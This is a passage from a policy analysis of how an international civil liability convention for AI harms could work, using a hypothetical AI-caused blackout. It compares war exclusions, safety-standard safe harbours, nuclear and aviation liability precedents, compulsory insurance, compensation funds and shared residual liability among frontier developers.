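Under **liability with a right to recover**, the families can claim from the developer without waiting for anyone to catch the attacker, and the developer can then try to recover the money from the attacker. This right is fair in principle but worth little in practice. If the terrorist had 200,000 dollars, the developer could recover at most one dollar for every 200,000 dollars of the loss. This option makes the developer an insurer against other people's crimes, so the case for it depends on the developer being better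 able than the victims to prevent misuse or spread the cost.

That case is weakest for State E's operation. A private company may have no realistic defence against a determined intelligence service, and State E could claim immunity if the developer sued it in another country's courts. State D's government could invoke State E's responsibility for breaking international law, but it would first need convincing evidence of who ordered the attack.

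A war clause copied from the Paris Convention would add another uncertainty, because State E acted in peacetime and its operation might not count as "hostilities". The developer would have an incentive to blame a foreign government for any sophisticated attack, while State D might prefer not to accuse State E publicly. A clearer rule would exempt the developer from liability only if the developer proved that the attack was part of an existing armed conflict. The rules for sabotage would then cover peacetime operations.

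The case for keeping the developer liable is strongest for stolen weights, because the developer chose how to guard them. Nuclear law provides a precedent. If stolen nuclear material causes an accident, the Paris Convention keeps liability with the operator that last had it, or with another operator that had accepted liability for it. The Vienna Convention does much the same, but it bars claims more than 20 years after the theft, even if its usual limit of ten years from the accident has not run out. Under that rule, if thieves took the weights in 2028 and caused the blackout in 2040, the families could sue until 2048.

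However, unlike a stolen fuel rod, stolen weights can be copied any number of times, so one theft could lead to many attacks over many years. An AI convention would therefore need a limit on the developer's total liability as well as a time limit. Drafters could set a shorter period than 20 years, as Tsalidis's bill does with its five-year rule for published weights.

The 2009 aircraft convention suggests a compromise between full exoneration and unlimited liability. An AI treaty could make the developer pay, say, the first $5 billion of loss from any deliberate attack, with a fund paying above that amount. The developer would have a reason to maintain its safeguards, and victims would have someone to claim from. If victims' families proved that the developer had been reckless, it would also owe the loss above $5 billion. This seems the best of the available models for terrorism and theft,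 since victims could be compensated even if the attacker were never found.

States have not embraced the model, though. They adopted the aircraft convention in May 2009, but the treaty database of Singapore's Centre for International Law lists it as not in force. Airlines also have a clearer security task than AI developers because they can screen everyone who boards. A developer may have to judge from a few lines of text whether a stranger is an engineer or a saboteur.

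### When insurers exclude war

A treaty can keep a developer liable for an attack that its insurer refuses to cover. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. State E's attack on the grid could well fall under this exclusion. These policies mainly cover losses from cyberattacks, but insurers could add the same exclusion to policies for AI developers.

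In the blackout case, suppose 5 billion of the developer's 15 billion dollars came from insurance. If the insurer relied on such an exclusion, the developer would have only 10 billion left, and victims would receive 25 cents for each dollar they lost instead of 37.5.

Disputes over these exclusions can also take years. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread to companies around the world. The American drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, and several refused to pay, arguing that their exclusions for warlike action applied. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, six years after the attack. Insurers have since written more explicit cyber exclusions, so Merck's success is weak evidence of how a court would read a newer policy.

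Treaty drafters could prevent insurers from using such exclusions against victims. The oil convention lets victims sue the shipowner's insurer directly. The insurer can rely on the owner's treaty defences, including war, and on the owner's wilful misconduct. It cannot rely on any other defence it would have had against the owner, such as a policy exclusion. A similar rule would make the developer's insurer pay for State E's attack unless the treaty itself exempted the developer.

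Insurers might respond by raising their prices or refusing to cover developers at all. Under the aircraft convention, if member states decide that insurance is unavailable or too expensive for air transport to continue, the fund may pay the airlines' share of the damages in return for a fee. The nuclear treaties make the state cover any shortfall in insurance, up to a limit. An AI convention without either kind of support could leave a developer legally liable for a state-backed attack but unable to pay the damages.

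### Military use

A war clause applies because of what caused the damage. A treaty can also exclude military systems altogether, even in peacetime. The aircraft convention excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service. An earlier oil treaty, the *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation*, excluded oil spilled from warships. The Paris Convention has no specific rule on military reactors, though its preamble refers to peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

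These exclusions are harder to apply to AI because an army and an electricity company can use the same model. If the treaty excluded every model with a military customer, a developer could escape civilian claims by signing one defence contract. Excluding only particular military uses would be safer, because the developer would remain liable for the blackout even if State A's armed forces used another copy of the model.

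The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is the kind of case such a treaty would leave out. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

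A clause like Article 9 would bar the families from claiming against an AI company because the strike was an act of armed conflict. The software's role is disputed, but the bar would apply even if the families proved that the company's system had chosen the school. Their remaining options would be a claim by Iran's government that the attacking state had broken the laws of war, or a voluntary payment from that state.

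There are reasons to keep such cases out of a civil liability treaty. Armed forces choose their targets and decide how thoroughly to check a system's output, and much of the evidence is secret. Governments would also be reluctant to join a treaty that let foreign courts examine their military operations. But the Paris commentary's reasoning, that war is the state's responsibility, helps victims only if the state pays. An AI convention could pair its war clause with a duty on governments to compensate civilians they unlawfully harm with AI. Major military powers would probably not support a treaty with this duty, so drafters who want those countries to join will find it easier to leave military harm to the laws of war.

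## Should following safety standards reduce a developer's liability?

Under the 2009 aircraft convention, an airline that ran a security system meeting international requirements is presumed not to have been reckless. An AI convention could offer similar protection to developers that follow safety standards, or penalise those that break them. Protection gives companies a reason to adopt good practices before an accident, but victims may receive less compensation if those practices fail.

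### Four ways to use a standard

Drafters could link standards to liability in four ways:

- Full defence: a developer that followed the standard owes nothing.
- Price of a cap: a developer that followed the standard pays only up to a limit, while one that broke it has unlimited liability.
- Breach as evidence: breaking the standard proves fault or triggers a presumption that the developer's model caused the harm, but following it does not excuse the developer.
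- Premiums only: courts ignore the standard, but insurers charge less to developers that follow it.

Proof of fault matters little under strict liability, unless the convention uses fault for a narrower purpose, such as lifting a cap on liability or denying a developer an exemption for harm caused by sabotage.

To compare the incentives, suppose the developer in the blackout case already meets the standard and could pay the full $40 billion. The blackout still has a one in a thousand chance each year. A safeguard that the standard does not require would cost $10 million a year and halve that chance.

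| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year | Saving from the extra safeguard | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with no link to standards | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Full defence | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Cap of $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| Breach triggers a presumption | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Standards affect premiums only, with $5 billion of insurance | $40 million, including premiums | $17.5 million to $20 million | Yes |

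A full defence and a cap both give the developer a strong reason to meet the standard, but a weaker reason, or none, to exceed it. The cap is milder because the developer would still buy a safeguard that cost 4 million, and victims would receive 25 cents for each dollar they lost instead of nothing.

Under the presumption, developers still have a reason to do more than the standards require, provided that victims can prove their case against a developer that complied. If the families had only an even chance of proving causation, the safeguard would save the developer 10 million, which would only cover its cost. In the last row, the saving is 17.5 million if the insurer ignores the safeguard and 20 million if it lowers the premium to match.

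American negligence law already treats standards as evidence of what care is reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks can carry legal weight because courts ask which precautions were reasonable, not just which were common. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo, so the tug's owner had still breached the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow every industry custom and still be negligent.

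### Which standards could a treaty use?

A court needs a standard precise enough to judge whether a developer broke it, and outsiders need a way to check compliance. Few AI standards meet both conditions.

The American standards agency NIST publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how organisations should identify and manage risks. Kierans and colleagues consider it a strong foundation but want it to require better safety documentation, in which developers would record how they investigated new dangers, what trade-offs they made and why. The framework would also define roles and processes that stop companies relying too heavily on automated decisions about risk. It would include governance templates, guidance on avoiding wilful blindness to risks, and a requirement to consult people with different expertise.

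Such records would help the families in State D. If the developer had known that its model sometimes issued shutdown commands, the file should show why it released the model anyway. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation also helps careful companies. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. That research concerned nuclear security, so it is indirect evidence about AI. A developer might write less down if it expected victims to obtain the file.

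Kierans and colleagues suggest federal certification and would encourage companies to take part by capping their liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear reactor operators. The comparison is loose, because American reactor operators need a federal licence whether or not they want the cap.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is closer to a usable international standard. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and includes commitments on risk assessment, security and reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, but it does not protect them from claims for compensation. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

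International standards bodies also have a joint committee on AI. Under one of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, outside firms can certify how an organisation manages AI, but a certificate provides little information about whether a particular model could shut down a power grid.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies later agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and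 will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits. It also lets each company use its own internal standards, so two developers could both comply while taking different precautions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a treaty could use the accord to require an audit, but not to define what a developer must do to pass.

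### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A treaty could create its own standards instead of borrowing them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Earlier treaty proposals set this threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

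Developers above the threshold would undergo three types of audit:

- Model audits would test for dangerous behaviour during development. Safety institutes or other public bodies would carry out some of the tests, with at least partial access to the model's internal workings.
- Security audits would check how well the developer protects its systems and model weights.
- Governance audits would examine how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

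Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, which are well established in other dangerous industries. The state would have to pause development of any model that a safety institute found to pose an unacceptable risk. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could visit data centres. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

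Their list of provisions has no rule on compensation, but a liability convention could use the audit results. If the company in State A had ignored an order to pause and its model then caused the blackout, a court could easily establish the breach. A passed audit would be much weaker evidence. Small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

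Scholefield and colleagues would also let the institutes require a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a one in 10,000 chance of damage to a reactor's core each year. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of data on pumps and valves. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI-caused blackout with similar confidence, so a treaty that granted immunity below a numerical risk level would reward developers for estimates that courts could not check.

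### The Illinois immunity bill

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give some developers close to a full defence against liability for "critical harms". It would protect developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

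A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

The protocol need only summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security. It must state whether outsiders will assess the model, but the developer may answer that they will not. The developer can also redact trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the code of practice. It could instead let a federal agency evaluate its models. Under the EU route, requirements meant for regulatory compliance in Europe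 would also protect developers from victims' claims in the United States.

The blackout killed enough people to fall under the bill. The victims' families could not recover damages from a developer that was merely careless and had met the bill's publication rules, if the grid software acted alone and a person who did the same would be guilty of a crime such as negligent homicide.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill SB 3444, arguing that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because fault does not usually matter for highly dangerous activities and intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has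 worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Munis also reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that it was still before a committee in April 2026, with a deadline of 24 April.

In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits starting in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer facing a possible $40 billion claim, a presumption in court would be a far larger penalty than these fines.

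### Milder safe harbours

Other American bills offer developers protection in return for outside checks. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* relies on independent verification organisations that the state attorney general would license. Citizen Portal reported that a witness told legislators a draft provision would give developers that completed verification a rebuttable presumption in court. In the blackout case, the families could still try to rebut it, for example with evidence that the developer had ignored a known flaw.

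Under the original version of California's SB 813, companies could similarly volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care in return for protection from some liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The bill stalled in 2025, and its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, planned to change the type of legal protection. The legislature passed it in late August 2026, according to Fathom (2026).

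Congress has moved more slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Treaty negotiators can therefore study several American models, but there is no federal standard they could adopt.

### Do standards make developers careful?

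Standards can fall behind the models they govern. Suppose the developer released its model in January 2027, an updated standard in June required a new test for grid software, and the blackout happened in December. A treaty that considered only the January standard would excuse the developer for skipping the new test. A treaty could instead judge the original design by the rules at release, and later monitoring and repairs by the rules in force at the time of the accident. This approach would be harder to apply to published weights, which the developer cannot recall.

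Companies also have an interest in writing weak standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors under SB 315 check whether a company follows its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. Supporters of independent verification would have one body build the model, another test it and a third set the standard, as in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. This separation helps, but an auditor paid by the developer still has a reason to be lenient. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty reduces that problem by giving public bodies a role in the model tests.

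Even an independent auditor can check the wrong things. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The organisation warns that poorly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. According to Kierans and colleagues, Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts, and serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

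These failures are a strong argument against making compliance a full defence, but a treaty could still use standards as a minimum. A breach would trigger presumptions against the developer, while compliance would leave its strict liability intact. Developers would object that they get too little in return for expensive audits. However, those that complied would avoid the presumptions and might pay lower insurance premiums, which insurers could base on the quality of a company's governance as well as its certificates.

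If negotiators had to offer a cap to win developers' support, they could limit it to developers with a recent independent audit. They could also withdraw it from any developer that knew of a serious danger and did nothing, even if the standard did not mention that danger. The developer in State A would then lose the cap if it had ignored its own engineers' warnings about the shutdown command, even if it had passed its audit.

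## Where would the money come from?

Even if strict liability makes the developer in State A owe the full 40 billion dollars, the developer can pay only 15 billion, 5 billion from insurance and 10 billion from its own assets.

The shortfall also weakens deterrence. Because the developer has only 15 billion dollars to lose, halving the one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a blackout cuts its expected losses by 7.5 million a year. It therefore won't spend 10 million a year on a safeguard that does this, though it would if it expected to pay for all the damage.

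Nuclear law deals with this problem by adding further payers above the operator's insurer.

### The nuclear layers

The Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its Brussels supplement provide three layers of cover, which bring the total to at least 700 million, then 1.2 billion, then 1.5 billion euros. All the member states jointly pay for the last layer. Each state's share depends 35 per cent on the size of its economy and 65 per cent on the power of its reactors, so a country without reactors still pays something.

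The American system under the Price-Anderson Act relies on the industry instead of other governments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the private insurance layer at about 500 million dollars and the industry pool above it at about 13 billion. Operators pay into the pool only if an accident uses up the private insurance, and then every reactor operator in the country owes a share, whoever caused the accident. The federal government is the next layer, but the law doesn't fix its contribution, which Congress would decide after the accident.

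The table applies both systems to the blackout, counting a euro as 1.15 dollars.

| System | Who pays | Amount | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels | Operator's insurance | €700 million | 2.0 per cent |
| | State where the plant stands | €500 million more | 1.4 per cent |
| | All member states jointly | €300 million more | 0.9 per cent |
| Price-Anderson | Operator's insurance | $500 million | 1.3 per cent |
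| | All reactor operators | $13 billion | 32.5 per cent |
| | Federal government | No fixed amount | Unknown |

The European layers would leave almost 96 per cent of the loss uncovered, and the first two American layers would leave about 66 per cent. Nearly all the difference comes from the American industry pool. That pool works because it is divided among more than 90 reactors, at roughly 140 million dollars each. If six frontier developers shared a pool of the same size equally, each would owe about 2.2 billion dollars.

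The American layers have also changed. Tran puts the original private layer at only 50 to 65 million dollars. Congress added the industry pool in 1975, and it gradually replaced most of the federal guarantee. An AI convention could follow the same path, with governments carrying more of the risk while the insurance market is small and withdrawing as it grows.

### Trout's case for a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear model to AI. Frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). The blackout would probably qualify because of both its cost and its target.

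Trout wants this liability to be strict, exclusive and limited. Strict liability would remove most defences, though a developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Exclusive liability, known in nuclear law as channelling, would make the developer alone liable. Trout wants this partly for financial reasons. If victims could sue the developer, the data centre and the deployer over the same blackout, all three would need cover, and insurers would have to hold capital against the same accident several times.

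The cap is harder to defend, since it seems to help the developer at the victims' expense. Trout replies that a developer already can't pay more than it has. If lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and require the developer to insure up to it, victims receive more than they would under unlimited liability without insurance.

The table shows what victims of the blackout would receive if insurers were willing to sell the developer 25 billion dollars of cover. It does not include the cost of the premiums.

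| Rule | From insurance | From the developer's assets | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, insurance optional | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Cap of $25 billion, insurance optional | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Cap of $25 billion, compulsory insurance up to the cap | $25 billion | Nothing | $25 billion |
| Unlimited liability, compulsory insurance of $25 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $35 billion |

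As Trout argues, a developer with capped liability can end up paying more, but the extra money comes from the duty to insure, not from the cap. Victims do best when the developer stays liable for losses above the insured amount.

### The case for unlimited liability

Germany and Japan already use the rule in the table's last row for nuclear power. Operators there have unlimited liability but must hold only a limited amount of insurance. This answers Trout's argument that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability, because an insurer's exposure stops at the limit of its policy.

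Trout also argues that once a developer risks losing something like 200 billion dollars, more liability will make it do less AI development without making it more careful. Trout sees the reduced development as a drawback, because AI may bring large benefits that developers don't capture. Supporters of unlimited liability can answer that a developer should do less when the risks outweigh the benefits, and that it can judge this properly only if it expects to pay for all the harm.

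Caps also affect rich and poor companies differently. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024. Paying damages up to a $25 billion cap would take about three months of that profit, but would bankrupt a smaller developer.

According to Trout and colleagues, law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to award larger punitive damages after a near miss, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it caused.

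Unlimited liability, with compulsory insurance up to a set amount, is the better design for victims. Negotiators may still need to cap liability to win over the states where developers are based. If so, they could set the cap far above the amount of compulsory insurance and remove it for developers that ignored known dangers.

### What AI insurance covers now

The insurance market could not supply 25 billion dollars of cover today. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from general policies, such as cyber or professional liability cover, that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers had not priced the risk, and many did not know how much of it they carried.

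Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to do this. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of these forms.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, covering false outputs, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits of up to 50 million dollars. The highest limit is about an eighth of one per cent of the loss in the blackout case, and it would take a hundred policies of that size to provide the 5 billion dollars of cover the developer is assumed to have. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Their forecast may be optimistic, because Trout works for the Artificial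 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market.

The deployer in State C might have no useful cover even if it bought one of these policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. If the developer's model issued the shutdown command, the deployer's insurer would refuse to pay. If nobody could tell whether the model or the deployer's settings were to blame, the insurer and the deployer would argue over that before any payment was made. A convention that made the developer insure its own model would avoid this gap.

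### Why one flaw can exhaust an insurer

Insurers exclude these losses because one flaw can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 firms policies that each cover up to 10 million dollars, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in any year. On average ten firms claim, costing 100 million. If the failures are independent, more than 20 firms will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer holding 200 million is fairly safe.

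Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only risk is a flaw that would make them all claim at once. The average cost is still 100 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer needs 10 billion. It must hold 50 times as much capital for the same expected loss, and it will either charge for that capital or refuse to insure the firms.

The real market resembles the second case, which is the worse one for insurers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of the models businesses use, and that three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing. Businesses can reduce the risk by keeping a second provider's model as a backup, but agents built on different models can still share a security weakness or trigger one another's failures.

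A court ruling can also raise the cost of thousands of insurance policies on the same day. A convention with fixed rules would reduce that legal uncertainty once in force, but insurers would first have to reprice existing policies.

Trout and colleagues expect a loss in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They consider losses above 50 billion nearly impossible to insure privately. The loss from the blackout falls between these figures, so a convention couldn't safely rely on private insurance to cover all of it.

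Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Investors put a sum in trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't, and push developers towards tougher safety standards. The bonds are expensive because the whole sum must sit in trust, and Trout and colleagues note that they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also know much less about a model's dangers than the company that built it.

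### How should a duty to insure work?

Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. A developer that goes bankrupt may not have enough money to pay for the harm it caused. The fastest-moving developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium turns that distant risk into a yearly bill. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest companies would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.

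*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to insure, and only against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. It warns against letting them meet this duty through a captive, an insurer that a company sets up and owns to cover itself. A very rich developer's captive might have enough money to compensate victims, but no outsider would check the developer's safety or refuse to cover a dangerous model.

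The duty to insure could also backfire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms in their loans, so aircraft stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped until governments stepped in. If insurers abandoned AI after the blackout, a strict duty would force even careful developers to shut down, an outcome that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls a "pyrrhic victory".

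The paper's alternative is a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own jointly. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, that body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing ignored warnings to the company's board and the regulator. A mutual of six developers would have far fewer members to share a loss, but each would have a strong reason to watch the others.

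### Would insurance make developers careless?

A developer that has passed its risk to an insurer has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, charging more for risky behaviour and inspecting what they insure. A developer that had to pay the first $1 billion of any claim would still have a reason to prevent the blackout, though a weaker one than if it had to pay the whole claim.

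Trout expects insurers to do more than this for catastrophic risks. Claims would be too rare for insurers to base prices on, so they would have to study how AI systems fail. They would probably pool their capacity in one group, which would remove the usual fear that a competitor will profit from their safety research.

But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, argue in Lawfare that insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that reduce those risks. Insurers' record of preventing harm is mixed. In American industry, injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, when insurers sent engineers into factories, though technology was also improving. In cyber insurance, Trout and colleagues found evidence that lawyers hid the findings of investigations to protect clients from lawsuits. The disclosure duties that help victims prove their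 case would therefore also help insurers prevent accidents.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims when insurance is too small to cover the damage or when no company is liable. The international oil fund charges every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, at a fixed rate per tonne. AI has no equally obvious unit to charge for, and designs for AI funds differ on who should contribute and when victims should be paid.

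Erdélyi and Erdélyi model their fund on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies in each sector would have to pay in advance, with riskier companies paying more. The fund could base the charges on what victims might win in court. It would pay victims where liability law fails because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because a lawsuit would be too uncertain or complex. A victim who accepted the money would give up the right to sue.

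Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that schemes that pay regardless of fault can encourage carelessness, and their main answer is risk-based charges. They think it very unlikely that a disaster would be large enough to empty the fund. To cover the 25 billion dollars that the developer in State A can't pay, six companies would each have to contribute about 417 million a year for ten years, and the blackout might happen in the second year, before most of that money had been collected.

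Lawmakers could create a fund for the AI uses that the EU's AI Act already lists as high-risk. The provider of each high-risk system would contribute, or its distributor if the provider was outside the EU. People would claim for death, physical injury or recognised psychological harm without proving that the system was defective, and the fund could try to recover the money from a responsible company. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to calculate contributions. Germany's fund for victims of untraceable drivers, for example, charges motor insurers according to the number and type of vehicles they cover.

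This fund would be quick and fairly cheap, but narrow. At a hypothetical 2 million dollars per death, it would pay 600 million dollars to the families of the 300 people killed in the blackout. It would leave the other 40 billion dollars of losses to liability law.

**State-backed compensation.** *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a no-fault scheme for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision with temporary exemptions from some rules. The state would back payments to people harmed by a test that followed the rules. People harmed by the blackout would qualify only if the grid software was part of such a test.

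State backing is easier to justify for a sandbox experiment than for ordinary commercial AI, because the government approved the experiment. Taxpayers need not bear the whole cost. Tran's model is the vaccine injury programme, whose American version is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar scheme could charge companies to enter the sandbox, and charge more for riskier tests to discourage carelessness.

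**Shared residual liability.** Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make frontier developers pay for one another's catastrophes. If the damages exceeded what the responsible developer could pay, the other developers would cover the rest. Each one's payment would depend on a risk score:

payment = shortfall × (developer's risk score / sum of the other developers' scores, including its own)

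The sum leaves out the developer that caused the accident. Friedman suggests basing the score on computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and revenue from AI. A simple version would average each developer's share of these three measures. A developer with 60 per cent of the computing power, 50 per cent of the parameters and 40 per cent of the revenue would score 50. If the other two contributors scored 30 and 20, the three developers would pay 12.5 billion, 7.5 billion and 5 billion dollars towards the blackout's 25 billion dollar shortfall.

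Friedman intends the score to reward safety, but these three inputs mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same amount as before. The formula would need to include audit results or measured failure rates to give developers a reason to improve their safety.

The obvious objection is that developers will take more risks if their rivals pay for the harm they cause. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer spend all its own money first, so that it loses as much as it would without the scheme. Friedman adds that the public already bears the cost when reckless companies go bankrupt. The scheme would shift that cost to rivals, who understand the technology and can press one another to be careful, though they may need an exemption from competition law to cooperate.

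If bankruptcy is required first, a careful developer might collapse and a less scrupulous one might buy its models. Friedman therefore also considers using a fixed sum, a percentage of the developer's resources, or a decision by a public authority as the trigger. The developer could then have to repay its rivals over time.

| Design | Who contributes | Measure | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
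| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, by sector | Risk, perhaps based on likely court awards | Liability law fails because harm was unforeseeable or the case is too uncertain or complex |
| Fund for high-risk systems | Providers or distributors | Still to be chosen | Death or injury from a high-risk system |
| Tran | Backed by the state | Could follow the vaccine programme's charge per dose | Harm from a test that followed the rules |
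| Friedman | Other frontier developers | Computing power, parameters and AI revenue | Damages exceed the responsible developer's means, or another set threshold |

Friedman's scheme is the only one of the four aimed at a loss as large as the blackout. Its weakness is that it collects the money after the disaster. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that charging companies then adds to their financial troubles. A developer might receive a bill for $12.5 billion just as investors were deserting the whole industry. A convention could combine shared liability for the larger losses with a modest fund, paid in advance, for immediate help to injured people and bereaved families.

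### What should governments charge?

Suppose the developer pays its $15 billion and an industry pool the size of the American nuclear one adds $13 billion. State A would have to pay the remaining $12 billion for victims to be fully compensated, and a larger disaster could require more.

Tran objects to making taxpayers bear private companies' risk, but Trout and colleagues point out that governments bear it anyway, because they can hardly refuse to help after a disaster and companies know this. A government that promises the money in advance can demand security measures, openness and a fee in return. Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the American government a modest surplus, whereas its terrorism insurance programme is a subsidy, and there is some evidence that it encouraged risk-taking.

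With a one in a thousand chance of the blackout each year, a fair fee for State A's 12 billion dollar guarantee would be 12 million dollars a year. If a safeguard halved that chance and the government halved the fee, the developer would save 6 million dollars a year. Under a free guarantee, the safeguard would save the developer nothing on that layer.

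## What if the damage is too large to compensate?

The blackout in State D costs more than the developer can pay, but an industry pool and State A could together cover the rest. If an AI system helped terrorists release a biological weapon, the damage could run to trillions of dollars, more than any such arrangement could cover. Critics of liability doubt that the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful about a disaster on that scale.

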